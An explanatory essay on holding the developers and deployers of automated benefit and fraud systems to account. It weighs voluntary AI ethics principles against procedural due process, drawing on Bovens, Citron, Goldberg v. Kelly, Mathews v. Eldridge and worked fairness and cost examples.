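# Holding AI developers to account: ethical principles and procedural due process

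## What it means to hold the makers of an algorithm to account

Algorithmic accountability is a relationship in which those who make or use an algorithm must explain it to someone who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. The subject has grown as public bodies have used software to award benefits, collect debts and look for fraud. Companies and governments have responded to worries about such systems with lists of ethical principles for AI. Procedural due process is an older legal requirement that a government follow fair steps before it takes away someone's liberty or property. People disagree about how much either the principles or due process protects a person subject to an automated decision.

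In a hypothetical case, a woman loses her job at the end of January and claims unemployment benefit for the remaining nine weeks of the quarter. In April she receives a computer-generated letter saying that the agency has found fraud and stopped her benefit, and that she must repay what she received. The letter gives no further reason. Her old employer had reported $5,200 in wages for the quarter, all of which she earned in the first four weeks. The agency's software divided that sum by the quarter's thirteen weeks and credited her with $400 for each one, including the nine in which she had truthfully declared no earnings. She calls a caseworker, who can see the word "fraud" on a screen but not the calculation. The agency tells her that a software company built the system, but the company has no contract with her and does not take her call.

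Who owes her an explanation: the agency, the caseworker or the company?

### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

Later writers on algorithms have mostly started from the definition in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, though the possibility of consequences is enough. An organisation that publishes only what it likes, when it likes, is not giving an account in this sense, because it is under no obligation. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish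 anyone but often obtain redress.

By Bovens's definition, the agency in the invented case is accountable to an appeal tribunal, the courts, legislators and auditors. The caseworker is accountable to a supervisor, and the software company is accountable to the agency, which can withhold payment under the contract. The company is not accountable to the claimant. The definition shows this gap but doesn't establish whether the company should be accountable to the claimant.

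Putting its source code online would probably do very little to make the company accountable. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, because disclosure does not by itself involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Deborah Johnson, in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022), adds that, in practice, information is useful only to an audience that can understand it, trade secrecy limits what companies must reveal, and whoever discloses also chooses what to leave out. With machine learning, where software derives its own rules from data, even the programmers may not know exactly how it reaches a result.

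Johnson argues that accountability is a social practice, and that people are still building that practice for algorithms. Bovens described settled practices, in which both sides accept that an explanation is due. Johnson thinks a president can't escape accountability simply by denying that the public deserves an answer, though Bovens's definition, read strictly, would allow it. Even demands that are refused can start a new practice, because they put pressure on the actor and spread the belief that an answer is owed. On her view, the claimant's phone call had some value, even though it didn't help the claimant that month.

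Johnson drew a comparison with a collapsed bridge. Investigators ask whether a beam was flawed, whether the engineers specified the wrong dimensions, whether the contractor installed it badly and whether traffic exceeded the planned load. Each question relies on a known standard and a known party who should have met it. Software has far fewer such standards. There is no clear standard, for example, for how a programmer may spread quarterly wages over weeks, or for how accurate a fraud detector must be before an agency switches it on. Johnson found that the norms for choosing data, setting weights and declaring a model accurate were informal where they existed at all, and she thought the norms for using algorithms needed even more attention.

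Since 2022, lawmakers have filled part of that gap, most visibly with the EU's AI Act, which sets binding obligations by level of risk. Johnson's view of who should be held accountable still holds up. She argued that it must be the people who design and use an algorithm, because the algorithm itself cannot hold obligations, respond to interrogation or face consequences. Language models can now produce fluent explanations on request, which weakens her point about interrogation, but fining a model would still serve no useful purpose.

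### A quality or an arrangement

"Accountable" also has a looser meaning, and switching between the two meanings causes much confusion. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is a developer's openness, responsiveness and willingness to explain, while the mechanism is something other people do to the developer, whether or not the developer is willing.

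Accountability as a virtue is hard to measure because people disagree about its standards, which change with the role and the period. It is also easy to invoke. Bovens cites Melvin Dubnick's survey of bills proposed in the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. In each two-year term, between 50 and 70 bills had "accountability" in the title, and most of them hardly used the word again.

The virtue of accountability and the mechanism don't always occur together. Careful and candid engineers may answer to nobody outside their firm. A heavily audited agency may still treat people badly, and Bovens reports a worry about an "accountability trap", in which officials under constant scrutiny get better at satisfying those who scrutinize them without serving the public any better. He does think the mechanism helps to produce the virtue, but only evidence can show how often it does.

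### What the published principles contain

Ethical principles, the general statements of value that an organisation says will guide its AI, fall mostly on the virtue side. Australia's government published a typical set in 2019. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) lists its eight principles as accountability, contestability, fairness, transparency and explainability, safety and reliability, the protection of privacy and security, human-centred values, and the wellbeing of people, society and the environment. The contestability principle calls for a timely process by which people can challenge an AI system's use or outcomes, which the claimant lacks. But the principles are voluntary, so an agency would not break the law merely by ignoring them.

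Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed AI ethics guidelines and found emerging agreement on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. According to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), they found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies (22.6%) and government agencies (21.4%) wrote the largest shares. The documents covered eleven principles in total, but none appeared in every document. A later count by the AI Ethics Lab in Boston, which *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduces, found 117 documents from 2015 to 2020, with companies again the largest source. The total is certainly higher now.

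Reviews of other samples have produced similar lists. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) tabulates several of these reviews, including a review of 22 guidelines that found agreement only on accountability, privacy and fairness, and a review of 27 guidelines that added transparency.

The agreement is largely in vocabulary. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differ on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to implement them. "Fairness" in a fraud detector could mean equal error rates for men and women, or it could mean that nobody loses money because of a bad average, and a system could meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

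Developers enact a principle when they turn it into design choices, tests, staffing and refusals. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) attributes the persistent gap between principle and practice to a lack of detail in ethical frameworks, which rarely explain what to do about data, model behaviour or monitoring after release. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), citing the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, sees little evidence that these documents have changed how anyone designs AI.

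### Notice, a hearing and the price of both

American law gives the claimant firmer protection, at least against the agency. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid federal and state governments to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. The leading case on benefits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City residents brought it after officials stopped, or were about to stop, their welfare payments without a hearing. After they sued, the city began sending recipients a letter giving its reasons and allowing them seven days to ask a higher official for a review on paper, but it held any full hearing only after payments had stopped.

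The Court accepted the letter and the seven days' notice but rejected the rest of the procedure, because a person wrongly cut off from welfare loses "the very means by which to live while he waits". Before stopping payment, the city had to let recipients put their case in person, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer if they had one. Written statements were not enough, since most recipients lacked the schooling to write effectively and could not pay for help. The decision-maker had to be impartial, which excluded anyone who had taken part in the original determination. They also had to base the decision only on the rules and the evidence from the hearing, and state their reasons.

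The invented case shows the value of each step. The claimant could use her pay slips to answer a reason such as "Our records show that you earned $400 a week in February", whereas the word "fraud" alone gives her nothing to rebut.

Justice Black dissented. The government, he objected, would have to go on paying people money it did not owe and could rarely recover, and a court that weighed interests in this way offered no clue to how it would weigh them next time. Six years later the Court supplied a formula. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote that deciding what process is due generally means considering three factors:

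- the private interest that the official action will affect;
- the risk of an erroneous deprivation, meaning that the government wrongly takes something to which the person is entitled, together with the probable value of extra safeguards in reducing that risk;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort the extra safeguards would cost.

Eldridge lost his disability benefits after a state agency reviewed his medical records, and he argued that he should have had a *Goldberg*-style hearing before they stopped. The majority ruled against him. Because disability benefits do not depend on financial need, it expected less hardship than in welfare cases, though it conceded that a final decision took more than a year. It also reasoned that doctors' reports suit a written procedure better than disputes about whether a witness is truthful, and that extra hearings would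 cost money, some of which might otherwise go to deserving claimants. The two dissenters, Justices Brennan and Marshall, thought the prediction of limited hardship was speculative. They noted that a lender had foreclosed on Eldridge's home and that his family was sleeping in one bed.

The decision gives agencies less freedom than it may appear to. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), which reprints the opinion with a summary, lists among the grounds that beneficiaries had full access to the agency's information and reasons before payments ended, and could reply in writing. The claimant with the $400 problem had neither that access nor a chance to reply.

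Applying the second factor requires an error rate, and the parties in *Mathews* could not agree on one. Officials had reversed 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that people appealed, but only 3.3% of decisions overall, a figure that in effect counts every unchallenged termination as correct. Powell called such statistics relevant but not controlling, and held that the rules should follow the risk of error in the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions. The legal scholar Danielle Citron later objected that this balance fits software poorly, because one mistake in a program can recur in thousands of files.

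English administrative law provides similar protection through the common-law duty of procedural fairness, which gives people a chance to answer the case against them before an unbiased decision-maker but includes no general duty to give reasons. In EU law, Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to hear people before taking a measure that would adversely affect them, to give them access to their file, and to give reasons for decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation adds a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing.

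### Who built it and who used it

These duties fall first on public authorities, but the $400 error may have started elsewhere. The developer is the company or team that designs, builds or configures a system, and the deployer is the agency or firm that uses it to make decisions about people. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, holds both responsible, the providers for what they create and the public bodies for what they buy and use. She says a forum needs to examine separately how the software arrived at its output and what the officials then did with it. She observes that algorithms in the public sector more often inform a human decision than replace one. The quality of human review, meaning a person's check on the output before or after it takes effect, is therefore part of what needs explaining.

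Suppose that in the invented case, agency officials decided to treat any mismatch between declared and reported earnings as suspected fraud. They hired a contractor as project manager to turn that policy into requirements, keep the schedule and run the acceptance tests. With a deadline close, the manager dropped the test for people with uneven earnings. The vendor's engineers had instructions to compare weekly declarations with quarterly wage reports, and they divided the quarterly figures by thirteen because that was the obvious method. The agency then began sending the letters without asking caseworkers to read them. Each party now has a true reason to blame another. The agency did not write the calculation, the vendor built what the requirements described, and the manager had the agency's signature on the test results.

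Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which an organisation's conduct results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can deal with it by holding the whole organisation liable, by blaming whoever is at the top, by blaming any member for the conduct of all, or by working out each individual's share. He thinks the last is morally the most adequate. Holding the whole organisation liable is much the easiest for a court, which need not find out who chose the thirteen. But Bovens had a single public body in mind, and here the people involved work for three organisations. An order against the agency would get the claimant her money back, but the vendor might go on selling the same calculation to other states.

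In the United States, the state action doctrine is a further obstacle to her holding the vendor to account. Constitutional duties bind the government, and they bind private parties only when a court can attribute their conduct to the government. The question of attribution has come before the courts in lawsuits over Michigan's automated unemployment-fraud system.

### Where the camps part

One view is that the developers should have put their own principles into practice by testing for uneven earnings and refusing to ship a system that accused people without a human check. Another is that the claimant should have had enforceable rights to notice, reasons and a hearing before the agency stopped her benefit, because she cannot invoke a developer's good intentions. A third is that the agency should have measured the error rate of the whole system before sending any letters, and that some uses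 should be ruled out, since many people with a good case never appeal.

They part on four questions of fact and law:

- **Do stated principles change what developers do?** If they seldom do, the first camp needs some other force to produce the conduct it wants.
- **Do notices, appeals and human review correct wrong decisions?** The second camp's remedy depends on people contesting decisions, and on reviewers who are willing to overrule the machine.
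- **Can due process duties reach the company that built the system?** If they stop at the agency, the party that made the error may never have to explain it to anyone but its customer.
- **Do organisations obey binding procedural rules?** A duty to give reasons achieves little if an agency can meet it with a form letter, and a duty to test a system before use is open to the same evasion.

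## The case for ethical principles carried out by developers

The decisions that hurt the claimant in the invented case were months old when she opened her letter. Agency officials had decided to treat a mismatch in earnings as fraud, engineers had divided by thirteen, and the project manager had dropped the test that would have exposed the error. Supporters of ethical principles for developers start from this order of events. They argue that the builders of a system can prevent a bad decision, whereas a tribunal can usually only reverse it. Few of them think that a list of values on a website protects anyone, but they expect builders to prevent bad decisions more reliably if they hold themselves to stated principles.

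### Choices made before anyone claims

A team building a fraud detector first picks a target variable, which is what the software will predict. Nobody can observe fraud directly, so the team needs a stand-in. If it uses past cases in which the agency recovered money, it groups people who lied with people who misread a form. The team also picks the data. If investigators used to concentrate on one district, the records will show more fraud there even if fraud was no more common there. The team also sets an error threshold, the score above which the software flags a claim, and decides who may override a flag and what that person sees on the screen.

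None of these choices concerns a particular claimant, so no claimant receives notice of them. An appeal can establish that one flag was wrong, but it seldom covers why the threshold was set where it was.

Kirsten Martin (2018), in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, argues that algorithms are value-laden in that they have moral consequences, reinforce or undercut ethical principles, and affect people's rights and dignity. She therefore holds a firm that develops an algorithm responsible for the values in it. She also holds the firm responsible for "who-does-what" in the decision, because whoever designs software to take over some tasks and leave others to people is also designing those people's jobs. If the design prevents them from taking responsibility, Martin concludes, the designer should be held accountable for the ethical implications of the algorithm in use.

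On Martin's argument, a vendor takes on more responsibility when its design keeps people from finding and fixing mistakes, so it cannot excuse itself by saying that the system is too complex for anyone to follow. The caseworker in the invented case saw only the word "fraud", so she could not spot the mistake, judge how serious it was or correct it. If the screen had shown $5,200 divided by thirteen, with a box for the actual pay dates, much of the responsibility would have passed to her and to the agency.

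One reason to hold the vendor responsible, even though the agency chose to buy the system, is that the vendor knows how the calculation works, and a design is hard to change once an agency depends on it. Another is that the vendor chose its market. People expect a benefits agency to give reasons for its decisions, and a company that would rather keep its method secret can sell elsewhere.

Some developers reject this responsibility. One developer interviewed for *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) held that a creator never knows how others will apply a technology, so whoever applies it is responsible for questioning its ethics. That is a fair point about a general-purpose tool, but a poor defence for a system that a vendor built to one agency's specification.

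A developer's well-designed tool can still fail in a badly run office. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a personnel officer who ranks job applicants with software that scores their CVs. She is poorly trained and short of time, and her managers encourage her to use the tool for every post, including posts it does not suit. If asked for her reasons, she can truthfully say that the tool seemed the fairest and most accurate method available. That answer does not help a rejected applicant, because she does not know the tool's limits, and punishing her would not fix anything. Loi and Spielkamp conclude that if the public can question the administration but not the developer, the answers it gets are only a formality. They also deny that the problem is limited to "black box" models, whose workings nobody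 can state as rules.

Loi and Spielkamp then read 16 guideline documents on AI in the public sector and sorted the relevant requirements under three headings: identifying who is responsible, being transparent towards the public, and opening systems to auditors. A vendor that followed such guidelines would, roughly, keep a record of who decided what, help the agency explain the system to the public, and let someone else check it. Some of the guidelines described processes that amount to an audit, but Loi and Spielkamp found that the debate needed more clarity about what auditors are entitled to and what an audit is for. In Bovens's terms, such guidelines identify an actor but only outline a forum.

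### Where there is no specific rule

The second argument for principles is that law is slow and leaves gaps. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholar Sonia Katyal argued against relying only on the state. American legislators were reluctant to act, and companies knew far more about their own systems than outsiders did. Trade secrecy made this worse, as courts often refused to let defendants see the source code of software that had produced the evidence against them. Katyal proposed working from inside the firms, through codes of conduct, statements of a system's likely impact on people, and protection for whistleblowers. Her example of a whistleblower was Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking his nondisclosure agreements when he described how Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. Several federal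 inquiries followed his disclosure.

Katyal did not oppose regulation, and the EU's AI Act has since weakened the premise that legislators will not act. Her programme also depends on the state more than its title implies, because an engineer who can cite a code of conduct when she objects to a design still needs a statute to stop her employer from suing her.

New practices keep appearing that nobody has written specific rules for. Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with varying degrees of supervision, are a recent case. Australia's voluntary principles already cover them because they apply to any AI system. *Ethics by Configuration* examined 40,079 files from 8,893 open-source projects in which developers give such agents standing instructions. It found statements that correspond to one of the Australian principles in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. The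 statements were concrete. Those on accountability mostly required a human to approve the agent's work, and those on transparency mostly required the agent to explain and honestly report what it did.

So developers can turn values into instructions for AI agents without a legislator, though it is unclear how much outsiders gain. The researchers counted any instruction whose content matched a principle, even if its writer had only good engineering in mind. Most of the instructions concerned developers and maintainers. Fewer concerned the software's eventual users, and they rarely concerned society at large. Fairness, for instance, appeared as accessibility and translation into other languages. Nobody has yet tested whether the agents follow the instructions.

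Supporters of principles also point out that rules work badly on people who resent them. A doctor who believes in a patient's right to choose will make sure the patient understands the treatment, while one who thinks the doctor knows best can comply with the same rule by just getting the consent form signed. An engineer who must complete a fairness checklist can likewise take it seriously or just fill it in, though the medical profession can discipline doctors who breach its principles, and most developers face no such discipline.

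Some evidence suggests that a stated purpose helps staff refuse. A researcher at an international organisation told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that their unit did not share data about trafficking victims with the police because it was attached to the "protection part" of the work. Do-Ngoc and Carmel think this mandate legitimised a refusal that other people might have had to fight for. However, such a mandate is much firmer than a published value, because it defines what the unit is there to do.

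### Learning what a principle requires

In *The Gaps that Never Were*, Ruster and Davis (2025) dispute the "gap" that critics often describe between principles and practice. They think the metaphor wrongly implies that the two are separate, that work runs only from principles to practice, and that principles stay fixed. In fieldwork with three startups, they found that principles and practices were intertwined and that values changed with circumstances.

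Do-Ngoc and Carmel examined the idea in a field where one would expect agreement. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support who design, study or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. Researchers can usually blame commercial pressure when practice departs from principle at technology companies, but that explains less among people who all want to stop exploitation.

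The interviewees still disagreed widely, for example about privacy. One interviewee's organisation runs a chatbot for people who may be victims, and its designers assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no accounts, collects no IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a quick-exit button. An investigator who works with dark-web data said that privacy law mattered to them only as a duty to protect data already held, and that exploiters had no right to privacy. A third person, who also builds tools for police, saw value in linking records but thought that identifying individuals put the system in a different category of risk, and that the resulting limits on investigators were justified.

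Another team was building a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation. Frontline staff wanted it to include photographs, which would have helped to distinguish workers with similar names. The team weighed this benefit against the danger to workers if the photographs leaked, and decided not to include them. It could not have deduced that decision from the word "privacy" alone, because it first had to encounter the problem of similar names. This is what supporters mean when they say that people learn what a principle requires by working with it.

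They can also learn the wrong thing, or learn the right thing and be unable to use it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel trace a concern through four moments, and it can fail at each:

- **Perception.** An investigator who was asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling had nothing to add.
- **Judgement.** A supplier of corporate risk software recognised harm to workers but said that the business had to bring in revenue first.
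- **Action.** The developer of a tool for assessing forced labour at sea wanted to spend time with the people it would affect, and had neither the money nor the mandate.
- **Materialisation**, meaning whether the concern ends up in the system and stays there. Some tools lapsed when the staff behind them left.

Ethics training might help with the first of these, but it would do little for a developer without a budget. Do-Ngoc and Carmel instead want lasting arrangements: money for sustained work with affected communities, joint examination of how a team has defined its problem, and a record of the trade-offs it made and the alternatives it rejected. This still supports enacting principles during design, but it relies much less on individual conscience than the first argument did. The evidence is also thin, because fourteen people described their own conduct, nobody observed the systems in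 use, and the sample included no survivors.

The meaning of a principle can narrow as a team puts it into practice. In *The Narrowing of Values*, Moats describes long fieldwork with a Finnish start-up that created public registers of AI systems for the cities of Helsinki and Amsterdam. The start-up began with several principles and settled on transparency as the one that would enable the others. It chose to implement transparency through a register in which developers disclose risks, fairness measures and privacy considerations. The team consulted developers, city officials and residents, and made versions for different readers. By the end, transparency had come to mean that developers report on themselves. Moats regards some narrowing as inevitable and asks how easily outsiders' complaints could reverse it.

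Canca's (2020) distinction between core and instrumental principles could help a team notice this kind of shrinkage. The core principles are respect for autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm, and justice. Instrumental principles, such as transparency and privacy, are valuable to the extent that they protect the core ones. A city could then ask whether its register helps residents understand and challenge decisions. Adding entries will not help if nobody can use the register for that.

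### Fairness in a benefit-fraud model

Suppose a vendor has promised that its systems will be fair, and an agency hires it to build a model that scores each benefit claim from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of fraud. If a claim scores above the cut-off, the agency sends the claimant a letter and stops payment.

The team starts with the target. It cannot rely on past investigations, because investigators had mostly looked at younger claimants and the model would learn where they had looked. So it pays for full reviews of 2,000 closed claims, 1,000 drawn at random from people under 30 and 1,000 from older people, and it counts only deliberate false statements as fraud. The reviewers find 200 fraudulent claims in the younger group and 40 in the older one. The share in each group, 20% and 4%, is its base rate. (All these numbers are invented, and the model has not trained on any of these claims.)

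The next step is to choose a metric, and two engineers interpret "fairness" in different but sensible ways. One wants equal false-accusation rates, so that the same share of honest people is wrongly flagged in both groups, because an honest claimant's risk of being accused should not depend on her age. The other wants equal precision, so that the same share of letters is correct in both groups, because a caseworker needs a flag to be equally reliable whoever it concerns.

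At a cut-off of 70, the model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants in both groups, which satisfies the first engineer. But 32 of the letters to older people are correct and 48 are wrong, so an older person who gets a letter is more likely than not to be innocent. Among younger people, 160 letters are correct and 40 are wrong.

The cause is arithmetic. In any group,

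wrong letters ÷ correct letters = (honest claimants × false-accusation rate) ÷ (fraudulent claimants × share of fraud caught).

There are 4 honest claimants for every fraudulent one among the young and 24 among the old. If the model has the same false-accusation rate and catches the same share of fraud in both groups, the ratio of wrong letters to correct ones is six times as high for older people. With 48 wrong letters to older people, the agency would need 192 correct ones to reach 80% precision, but only 40 older claimants committed fraud. The agency could equalise both the false-accusation rate and precision by catching six times as large a share of fraud among the old as among the young, but this would create a new inequality. Otherwise, it needs the same rate of fraud in both groups or a model that never accuses an honest person.

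The second engineer proposes a cut-off of 90 for older people only. A third option is to use 90 for everyone.

| Cut-off | Group | Correct letters | Wrong letters | Honest claimants accused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for all | Under 30 | 160 | 40 | 5% | 80% |
| 70 for all | Older | 32 | 48 | 5% | 40% |
| 70 if under 30, 90 if older | Under 30 | 160 | 40 | 5% | 80% |
| 70 if under 30, 90 if older | Older | 24 | 6 | 0.6% | 80% |
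| 90 for all | Under 30 | 120 | 5 | 0.6% | 96% |
| 90 for all | Older | 24 | 6 | 0.6% | 80% |

Separate cut-offs make precision equal across the two age groups, but an honest young claimant is then eight times as likely to face an accusation as an honest older one. Setting the cut-off by age may also be unlawful. A cut-off of 90 for everyone reduces wrong letters from 88 to 11, but the conflict remains because precision still differs between the groups. It also increases the number of frauds the model misses from 48 to 96, out of 240.

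Before running the test, the team wrote down two limits. The model must accuse no more than 1% of honest claimants in either group, and at least 90% of the letters sent to each group must be correct. The first two options fail. The third meets the limit on false accusations, but only 80% of its letters to older people are correct. That figure is based on only 30 letters, so the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

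The team refuses to ship a system that stops payments. It offers one with a cut-off of 90 that asks the claimant for pay slips and continues payments until a caseworker has read them. An honest person who is wrongly flagged then has to do some paperwork but doesn't lose her rent money.

Such disputes arise with real systems. COMPAS, a program used in American criminal justice, scores defendants' risk of reoffending from a questionnaire about their criminal history and attitudes. ProPublica reported that the program was biased against black defendants, who were wrongly labelled high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a given score was about as accurate for black defendants as for white ones. Krishna Gummadi, who researches fairness in algorithms, told MIT Technology Review that both were right.

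### Stating the conflict

The vendor could have shipped any of the three versions and called it fair, which critics see as the problem with principles. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) observed in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* that most people can accept a phrase such as "social good" because it commits them to almost nothing. Such agreement may only postpone the argument. They drew on medical ethics, where Clouser and Gert had objected decades earlier that the principle of justice does not specify what is just, so people can read their own views into it while appearing to agree.

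Separate principles collide too. A House of Lords committee declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. But some algorithms diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors do, and may save lives, without being able to give such an explanation. A patient might reasonably choose the better diagnosis. Whittlestone and colleagues expected the worst collisions in four places:

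- better public services through personal data, against privacy and autonomy;
- more accurate predictions, against fair and equal treatment;
- personalised services, against solidarity and citizenship;
- the convenience of automation, against self-actualisation and dignity.

They wanted to keep principles as a shared starting point for standards and regulation, but proposed stating each conflict openly and then asking what sort of conflict it is. In a strict trade-off, nobody can have more of one value without giving up some of the other, and someone has to choose. Other tensions come from the limits of present technology or institutions, and research may ease them. The fraud model has both sorts. Better data could reduce its errors in every group, but no research will equalise all three rates as long as the model makes errors and the base rates differ between groups. Waiting is also an option,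 but people then go without whatever good the system would have done.

It is less clear that a developer should make that choice. Deciding how many honest people may lose a week's money for each fraud caught is a political judgement, and an engineer has no special claim to make it. Whittlestone and colleagues called for extensive public engagement and warned that cost-benefit figures often conceal value judgements. *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes that an independent ethics board, with members from several interested groups, interpret the principles for each military AI system. A benefits agency could set up a similar board.

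In the best version of this view, the developer finds the conflict, measures it, shows the table to people with a right to decide, and refuses to build the system if they choose something indefensible. This would have helped the claimant with the $400 problem, but only if someone on the team had thought of people with uneven earnings. This is a lot to expect of a vendor with a deadline. Publishing the table also gives critics the figures they need to attack the vendor, and under a voluntary principle the vendor decides whether to publish.

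## The case for procedural due process

Supporters of procedural due process want claimants to have protections that do not depend on a vendor's goodwill: a notice that gives reasons, a hearing before someone willing to find that the computer was wrong, and records of what the software did. Much of their case goes back to Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), which argues that the protections of *Goldberg* and *Mathews* weaken when software makes the decision, and proposes ways to restore them.

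### How code becomes policy

American administrative law distinguishes decisions about individuals from general rules. An agency that acts against someone because of the facts of her case owes her due process. An agency that adopts a general rneed not hear each person the rule affects. In a 1915 tax case, Justice Holmes thought such hearings impracticable. Congress later created a substitute by requiring agencies, in most cases, to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain the final version. Citron argues that software used to administer benefits decides individual cases and makes rules at the same time, without the safeguards required for either.

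Programmers can change a policy unintentionally when they translate it into code. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The agency would then enforce a harsher rule that legislators hadn't voted for and the public hadn't seen. Citron thinks such changes are likely because programmers rarely know the policy well, and because yes-or-no questions are easier to code than decisions that require weighing several factors.

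Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to handle food stamps, welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for low-income people. State programmers wrote its tables of rules, and a private vendor, EDS, built the software that applied them. By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law, and it took two years to correct. Another refused food stamps to people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. Other errors gave benefits to people who did not qualify, such as food stamps for students who did not work the required twenty hours a week. Caseworkers entered fictitious data to get round the errors, and officials issued 5,943 pages of workarounds.

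The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. Some of that increase may have come from caseworkers struggling with unfamiliar software rather than from coding mistakes. Citron called Colorado a worst case, but she thought milder failures might be more dangerous in one respect, because an illegal rule that causes no scandal can stay in the code for years.

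### Notices and hearings that fail

Colorado's system explained some refusals only with the words "Eligibility Denied". One family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. The system kept no audit trail, meaning a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, so the agency itself often could not find out why someone had been refused. Better drafting of the notices would therefore not have solved the problem.

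Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which could increase her food stamps, but the computer does not. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with her sister, or a programmer may have excluded anyone who stayed with relatives. The result may also have depended on whether she was a "beggar", a question that caseworkers using Colorado's system really did have to answer, though no federal or state policy told them to ask it. She could correct a factual mistake at a hearing, but an invented rule should have gone out for public comment. Without an audit trail, she cannot tell which mistake to challenge.

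Notice also has to reach the person affected. Lukoff argues in *Mailing It In* that due process now requires agencies to use modern technology that is reasonably likely to reach people, though paper mail is still the standard in public benefits.

If the woman gets a hearing, the officer may presume that the computer is right. Psychologists call this automation bias. People accept a computer's answer instead of looking further, sometimes even when they suspect a malfunction. *Goldberg* requires an impartial decision-maker, but courts generally look for a personal or financial connection to the case, so a habit of trusting software would not disqualify an officer. The strength of Citron's concern depends on how often reviewers defer to the computer, which is an empirical question.

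In *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), prison staff had negligently lost a prisoner's mail-order goods, and the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit afterwards was enough because nobody could have predicted the loss. An agency might similarly argue that it could not have held a hearing about a programming mistake it did not foresee. Citron answers that such mistakes happen all the time, so an agency that installs an automated system can expect them and provide a hearing before it stops anyone's benefits.

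### The cost of opening up a system

An expert who had examined the code could help overcome the officer's trust in the computer. But expert examination is expensive, and Citron expected courts to refuse it when they weighed costs and benefits under *Mathews*.

She thinks this calculation suits older procedures better than software. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court declined to require full hearings for short school suspensions, partly because schools would have to pay for one for every suspension. By contrast, an expert examines a program once, and if that leads programmers to correct a mistake, every later claimant benefits at almost no extra cost.

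Suppose, using invented figures, that one wrong decision costs a claimant $3,000, and that examining the system costs $500,000 and is certain to find the error.

| | One claimant | 1,000 claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of opening up the system | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Losses prevented | $3,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Balance | −$497,000 | +$2,500,000 |

A court will refuse the review if it considers only the person before it, but will order it if it counts all 1,000 claimants. The review covers its cost once it prevents 167 wrong decisions. With 1,000 claimants, the expected saving therefore exceeds the cost if the review has more than a one in six chance of finding the error.

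The number of claimants matters here because the main cost is fixed. If the safeguard were instead a longer hearing at $4,000 per person, it would cost more than it saved whether there was one claimant ($4,000 against $3,000) or 1,000 ($4 million against $3 million).

Citron's change is fairly modest, since Powell had already told courts in *Mathews* to consider the generality of cases. She wants them to notice that a cost they assume will recur may arise only once. A harder problem is that a judge needs some reason to think that 1,000 people share an error before ordering the review that would reveal it. A class action, in which one lawsuit covers many people, can supply that reason. Lawyers brought one in Colorado on behalf of residents whose benefits the state had delayed, wrongly cut or stopped without adequate notice.

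### Repairing the procedure

For individual cases, Citron would require every system to keep an audit trail, including the rules it applied at each step and the names of the people who entered the facts. Agencies would use the trail to write their notices. They would also train hearing officers about automation bias and make them explain in detail how much they relied on the computer. Citron cites research in which people with such training were more likely to question a computer's suggestions.

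In the hypothetical case, a notice based on an audit trail would have shown the claimant the division by thirteen, and she would have seen the mistake immediately.

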